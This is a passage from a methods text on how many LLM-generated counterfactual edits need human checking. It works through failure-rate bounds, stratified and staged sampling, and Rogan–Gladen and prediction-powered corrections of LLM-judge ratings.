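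Like Tian and colleagues, the authors gave extra attention to the cases their claims depended on. They checked every edit behind the results they present for individual questions, but only the random samples for whole-dataset results, where they expect errors to have little impact. This division of effort is sensible because a social bias question has only four or five concepts on average, and its faithfulness score is a correlation across them. One bad edit can therefore change that score considerably while barely affecting the average over 30 questions.

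## How many edits to check

The number of edits to check depends on how often the edits fail, how large the claimed effect is, and how many subgroups the study draws separate conclusions about. Fifty edits may be plenty for one claim and far too few for another based on the same data.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose raters check $n$ randomly chosen edits and find no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the sample could have been lucky. If the true rate is $e$, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-e)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is

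$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a researcher checks 10 edits and finds no failures, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. With no failures in 59 edits, the bound is about 5%, and with none in 299, it is about 1%. The bound is one-sided because the researcher only worries that the rate is too high. Dividing 3 by the number of edits gives nearly the same bound, except for very small samples.

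If $k$ edits fail, the bound is the value of $u$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

One failure in 62, for example, allows a true rate of 7.4%.

Both formulas assume that the sample is a small part of the whole set. If a study has only 100 edits and raters find no failures in 36 of them, at most 6% of the edits are failures at the same level of confidence, while the formula gives a limit of 8%.

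The table applies the bound to samples from earlier sections. I have worked out some of the counts from published percentages.

| Study | What counted as a failure | Failed | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automatic Reviewers*, each kind of harmless edit | The meaning changed | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| Tian and colleagues | Text unrelated to the feature's examples | 1 of 62 | 2% | 7% |
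| Choi and Kwon | The new answer did not become the best one | 5 of 88 | 6% | 12% |
| Matton and colleagues, social bias | Any error | 3 of 50 | 6% | 15% |
| Matton and colleagues, medical | Any error | 5 of 50 | 10% | 20% |
| Sen and colleagues, ChatGPT on sexism | The label did not flip | 14 of 100 | 14% | 21% |
| *DISCO* | The edit missed the target label | 86 of 510 | 17% | 20% |
| *Automatic Reviewers*, damaging edits | The edit was not minimal | 19 of 92 | 21% | 29% |
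| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B with FIZLE on film reviews | The label did not flip | 24 of 45 | 53% | 66% |

At a failure rate near 50%, halving the margin of about 15 points either way that 45 edits leave would take 180 edits.

The bound also assumes that edits fail independently, but the 92 damaging edits come from only 10 papers. A common adjustment divides the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of edits per original text and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures in edits of the same text. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the 92 edits would provide about as much information as 35 independent ones.

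### From a failure rate to a conclusion

A researcher can choose the sample size by working out how many failures her conclusion could survive. Suppose $f$ is a probability, so that every concept effect lies between −1 and 1, and she has chosen the sign so that the expected effect is positive. Let $D$ be the mean effect over all the edits, $V$ the mean over the valid ones and $F$ the mean over the failed ones. Then

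$$D = (1-e)V + eF.$$

Since $F$ can't be more than 1,

$$V \geq \frac{D-e}{1-e}.$$

The mean effect of the valid edits is therefore positive whenever the failure rate is below $D$. If $D$ is 0.08, the researcher needs an upper bound below 8%, which she can get by checking 36 edits and finding no failures, or by checking 100 and finding at most 3. If none fail, 14 checks are enough for an effect of 0.20 and 299 for an effect of 0.01.

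For other scales, she can divide the effect by the largest possible change. A drop of 1.42 stars on a scale from one to five counts as 0.355, which needs 7 clean checks.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes every failed edit has an effect of 1. Edits that leave the service unchanged usually have an effect near zero, which shrinks the average but doesn't reverse its sign. The bound also covers worse failures, such as an edit that leaves the service good and makes the food terrible.

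This bound has three limits. First, it assumes accurate raters. If they notice only half of the failures, a clean sample of 36 allows a true failure rate of up to about 16%, and the researcher needs 74 clean checks to get below 8%. Second, it ignores sampling error in $D$. If the 95% interval for $D$ runs from 0.05 to 0.11, it is safer to use 0.05, which needs 59 clean checks. Third, it does not cover off-target changes in edits that look valid, and the effects of those changes remain part of $V$.

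A researcher can often get a stronger result from the same failure rate by using the effects she measured. She removes the share $e$ of edits with the largest effects and averages the rest. This is the worst case, because no other set of failures of that size would leave a lower average. Suppose 100 edits have a mean effect of 0.08, and the 10 largest are all 0.30. If the failure rate is 10%, the simple bound can't guarantee a positive effect, but the other 90 edits still average 0.056. This version also works for measures with no fixed maximum, such as the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature.

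Comparing two effects takes more checks than showing that each is positive. Suppose the mean effect is 0.30 for service and 0.20 for food, and the claim is that service matters more. In the worst case, failures have inflated the first effect and reduced the second, so both failure rates must be below 5%, which is half the gap. That takes 59 checks with no failures for each concept, or 72 for 95% confidence that both rates are below 5%. Showing only that each effect is positive would take 9 such checks for service and 14 for food.

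A claim that a model ignores a concept also requires many checks. If the measured effect is 0.01 and a researcher wants to say that the true effect is below 0.05, she has to rule out the possibility that failed edits hid a larger effect. To do so, she must show that the failure rate is below 3.8%, which takes 78 checked edits with no failures.

### Enough edits in each subgroup

A low overall failure rate can hide a concept whose edits nearly always fail. If a study edits 20 concepts equally often, and every edit of one concept fails while all the others succeed, the overall failure rate is only 5%. A random sample of 59 edits would contain about three for that concept and would have a 5% chance of containing none.

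In a stratified sample, the researcher divides the edits into groups and draws a set number from each. The groups might be target concepts, directions of change (good to bad or bad to good) or lengths of text. If group $s$ makes up a share $W_s$ of all the edits and has an observed failure rate $e_s$, the overall rate is

$$e = \sum_s W_s e_s.$$

The weights matter when a small group supplies a large part of the sample.

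Stratifying ensures that raters see every group, but the number of items from each group still limits what the researcher can say about it. Choi and Kwon's proportional sample contains roughly 32, 31 and 25 items from the three categories of dilemma, of which one, two and two respectively are invalid. The upper bound on the invalid rate is 12% for all 88 items, but about 14%, 19% and 23% for the three categories. The sample therefore supports their overall result better than their comparison between categories, which is also one of their findings.

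Suppose a study covers food, service, ambiance and noise, and every checked edit passes. Checking 59 edits per concept, or 236 in total, then bounds each concept's failure rate at 5% with 95% confidence. For all four bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the study needs 86 checks per concept, or 344 in total. If the budget allows only 100 checks, the researcher can check the one or two concepts her main claim depends on and describe the others as exploratory.

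Pooling checks of different kinds of edit bounds only their average failure rate. In *Automatic Reviewers*, one author checked 10 edits of each of four kinds meant to be harmless, including spelling changes and deliberate language errors, and found that none altered a paper's content. Together, the 40 edits bound the average failure rate at about 7%, but the rate for language errors could be higher, because an inserted error is more likely to change the meaning than a switch to British spelling.

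### Checking in stages

Requiring a sample with no failures takes few checks but rejects many good sets of edits. If 2% of the edits fail, 36 checks have only a 48% chance of finding no failures, while 100 checks have an 86% chance of finding at most three. The researcher doesn't know the failure rate in advance, so it makes sense to start with a small sample and continue if the result is unclear.

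A researcher has to fix the stopping rule before she starts checking edits. Suppose she plans to accept the set if the first 36 edits contain no failures, and otherwise to continue to 100 and accept it if there are at most 3. Each rule alone has no more than a 5% chance of accepting a set with an 8% failure rate, but using both raises that chance to 7.5% because the set can pass in two ways. If she instead recalculates the bound after every edit and stops when she likes the result, the chance is even higher.

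A slightly larger sample solves the problem:

1. Raters check 45 random edits. If none fails, the set passes.
2. If one, two or three fail, raters continue until they have checked 102 edits in total. The set passes if no more than three have failed.
3. If a fourth edit fails at any point, the set fails and the raters stop.

This rule has a 4.9% chance of passing a set in which 8% of the edits fail. Stopping at the fourth failure saves work without raising that chance. If 40% of the edits fail, raters will reach the fourth failure after 10 edits on average.

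After a set fails, the researcher will probably change the prompt and generate new edits. Repairing only the failed edits in the sample leaves similar failures among the edits nobody has read. She then needs a new sample for the new edits, since the old one came from edits she no longer uses. Developing the prompt on separate texts also helps. *Automatic Reviewers* used 18 papers for this and kept 138 others for testing.

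### Checking the rejected edits too

Studies that filter edits automatically often have people check only the edits that passed. This measures the quality of the edits in use but doesn't show whether the filter helped or what it removed. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026), people checked both the edits that passed and the edits the filter removed.

A common test for stereotypes in language models compares the probabilities a model assigns to "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math". Stepanova and colleagues add a second comparison with the opposite attribute, "bad at math", because a model may assign a higher probability to both attributes for girls. Models gave such contradictory results on 17 to 30% of the stereotypes.

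Two LLMs wrote opposites and paraphrases of the original stereotypes in four languages. An automatic filter kept an opposite only if another model gave a probability above 0.8 that each sentence contradicted the other. Paraphrases had to be similar in meaning to the original and not contradict it.

For each language and each kind of edit, native speakers judged 100 pairs of sentences in random order. Of these, 80 had passed the filter, 10 had failed it, and 10 were controls that paired a stereotype with an edit of a different stereotype. In the table, "passed" and "filtered out" refer to the filter's decisions.

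| Language | Opposites: passed, people accepted | Opposites: filtered out, people rejected | Paraphrases: passed, people accepted | Paraphrases: filtered out, people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.5% | 2 of 10 | 97.5% | 3 of 10 |
| Spanish | 93.8% | 1 of 10 | 96.2% | 2 of 10 |
| Russian | 92.5% | 1 of 10 | 91.2% | 2 of 10 |
| Chinese | 97.5% | 0 of 10 | 96.2% | 0 of 10 |

(The main text of the paper gives 93.8% as the lowest figure for opposites, but its results table has 92.5% for Russian.)

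The raters rejected 78 of the 80 control items. But these controls, like the mismatched texts in the study of sparse autoencoder features, were easy to spot, so this result doesn't show that the raters would notice an opposite only slightly wrong.

Across the four languages, people rejected 15 of the 320 opposites that had passed the filter (5%) and 4 of the 40 that it had removed (10%). This difference could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the filter improved the opposites, and it discarded many that people found acceptable. Ten removed pairs per language are also too few to judge the filter in any one language, because if people reject one of the 10, the true rejection rate could be as high as 39%.

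Stepanova and colleagues say that the filter may be conservative and that they prefer a smaller set of good edits to a larger set with more failures. This is reasonable if the discarded edits resemble the ones that remain. But such filters can handle idioms badly because the models behind them often take idioms literally. The paper's example is the paraphrase "Blondes aren't the sharpest tools in the shed". If a filter removes idioms, the remaining edits test how models respond to plainly worded stereotypes.

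A researcher who wants the failure rate of everything the LLM wrote has to weight the failure rates of the edits that passed the filter and the edits it removed by each group's share of the total. Suppose the filter removed 30% of the edits, and people rejected 5% of those that passed and 10% of those it removed. The overall failure rate is then $0.70 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 6.5\%$.

### Correcting an LLM judge with a small human sample

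An LLM judge can rate every edit, and people can rate a random sample to correct the judge's overall acceptance rate for its errors.

Suppose a study has 2,200 edits. The judge rates all of them, and people rate 200 drawn at random, with these invented results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People say the edit is good | 152 | 8 |
| People say the edit failed | 16 | 24 |

The judge accepts 86% of the other 2,000 edits.

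The adjustment for a judge's error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, introduced earlier, is known as the Rogan–Gladen correction. It comes from medical testing, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of edits that the judge accepts, $q_1$ the share of good edits that it accepts (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the share of failed edits that it rejects (its specificity). The estimated share of good edits is

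$$\hat{\theta}_{RG} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, $q_1$ is 152/160, or 0.95, and $q_0$ is 24/40, or 0.60. The estimate is therefore $(0.86 + 0.60 - 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.84$.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the judge's average on the $N$ edits that people haven't rated and subtracts its average error on the $n$ edits that they have. If $\hat{Y}$ is 1 when the judge accepts an edit and $Y$ is 1 when people do, then

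$$\hat{\theta}_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j),$$

with a 95% interval of

$$\hat{\theta}_{PP} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\hat{Y}-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\hat{Y}}}{N}},$$

where the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the judge's errors and of its ratings. In the example, the judge accepts 84% of the human sample and people accept 80%, so its average error is 4 points. Subtracting this from 86% gives 82%.

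*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving the judge's ratings a weight $\lambda$ that depends on how informative they are. The table compares the estimates.

| Method | Share of good edits | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's ratings of 2,000 edits, uncorrected | 86% | ±1.5 points |
| 200 human ratings alone | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 84% | about ±7.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 82% | ±5.0 points |
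| PPI++, with $\lambda$ of about 0.6 | 81% | ±4.5 points |

The uncorrected figure has the smallest margin only because the margin leaves out the judge's bias. The Rogan–Gladen margin is larger than the margin from the human ratings alone, so in this case the researcher would do better to ignore the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

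A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer as PPI++. People accepted 152 of the 168 edits that the judge accepted (90%) and 8 of the 32 that it rejected (25%). The judge accepted 86% of the other 2,000 edits, so the weighted average of these rates is $0.86 \times 0.905 + 0.14 \times 0.25 = 81\%$. Chen, Lu and colleagues build an estimator on this idea and show that, for yes-or-no ratings in large samples, it is equivalent to PPI++ with the best weight. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen estimate, the weighted average always lies between 0% and 100%.

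### When Rogan–Gladen fails

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and failed edits equally often. When $J$ is close to 0, small errors in the other numbers become large errors in the estimate.

The formula gives no useful answer if the judge finds no failures. The corrected failure rate is then zero or negative for any error rates the researcher enters, as long as the judge does better than chance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which an LLM judge flagged none of the conversations but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

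Having too few failures in the human sample causes a similar problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often recommendation systems suggest items outside a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. If 5% of edits fail, a random sample of 100 contains only about five failures from which to estimate $q_0$. Researchers could add failures they wrote themselves, but the judge would probably catch those more easily than real ones, which would make the estimate of $q_0$ too high.

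In that study, the labeling form showed people the judge's verdict, which could have made the judge's error rates look too low. The paper acknowledges that its sample was too small to rule this out.

The judge's error rates must also be the same in the human sample as in the edits the researcher applies them to. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated error rates on a full test set and used them to correct results for easier parts of it. Of 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%. A 10-point error that left the corrected accuracy below 100% would be harder to notice.

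*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem in comparisons between language models. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one model's error rates to correct both can reverse the result. In one biology comparison, the corrected difference was confidently negative although the true difference was positive. In a simulation where the judge's $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shared correction was further from the truth than the judge's raw ratings.

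The same can happen when a researcher compares concepts. Suppose 85% of service edits and 80% of food edits are good. The judge accepts 95% of the good edits of both kinds, but it rejects 60% of the failed service edits and only 20% of the failed food edits. It then accepts about 87% of the service edits and 92% of the food edits, which puts them in the wrong order. If the researcher corrects both figures with the error rates for service, she gets 85% and about 95%, which keeps the wrong order and nearly doubles the gap. She needs a sample of human-checked edits for each concept to estimate the judge's error rates separately.

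*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is more careful. It uses 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs with known answers to correct for the errors of a judge that decided whether items from different reviewers were similar. Its confidence intervals allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates on both kinds of pair. It computes the intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from one paper are related. A researcher with several edits of each review could resample whole reviews in the same way. The paper states its assumption that the judge's error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs.

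### When prediction-powered inference fails

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about how the judge errs, but its basic version requires the human-checked edits to come from the same distribution as the rest. The researcher therefore can't check only the edits that the judge found doubtful, unless she weights the results. She must also fix the judge before using the human ratings. If she rewrites its prompt until it agrees with people on the 200 edits, its errors on those edits will understate its errors on the rest. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method separately and found that its confidence intervals had the coverage they claimed, while an earlier method needed much stronger assumptions.

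A valid interval may still be no narrower than the one from human ratings alone. *PPI++* adds the weight because the original method can give wider intervals when the judge is inaccurate. If the judge accepts every edit, the corrected estimate is the same as the human one, because the judge's average error in the human sample equals the failure rate that people found.

The margin also relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when failures are very rare. If people and the judge both accept every edit they see, the formula gives a margin of zero. But with 59 human ratings, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is still about 5%, so the researcher should report that bound instead.

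When the judge is informative, the method can also estimate the concept effect itself, and not only the share of good edits. Let $d_i$ be the measured effect of edit $i$. The mean effect of the valid edits is

$$V = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_i Y_i]}{\mathbb{E}[Y_i]},$$

and the researcher can estimate the top and bottom separately. Suppose that $d_i\hat{Y}_i$ averages 0.172 over the 2,000 edits that only the judge rated. In the human sample, replacing the judge's verdicts with people's lowers the same average by 0.012. The corrected numerator is 0.160, and dividing it by the 82% of edits that are good gives an effect of about 0.195. Unlike a correction that assumes failed edits have no effect, this one allows them to have any effect, because it uses the effects measured on the edits that people rejected.
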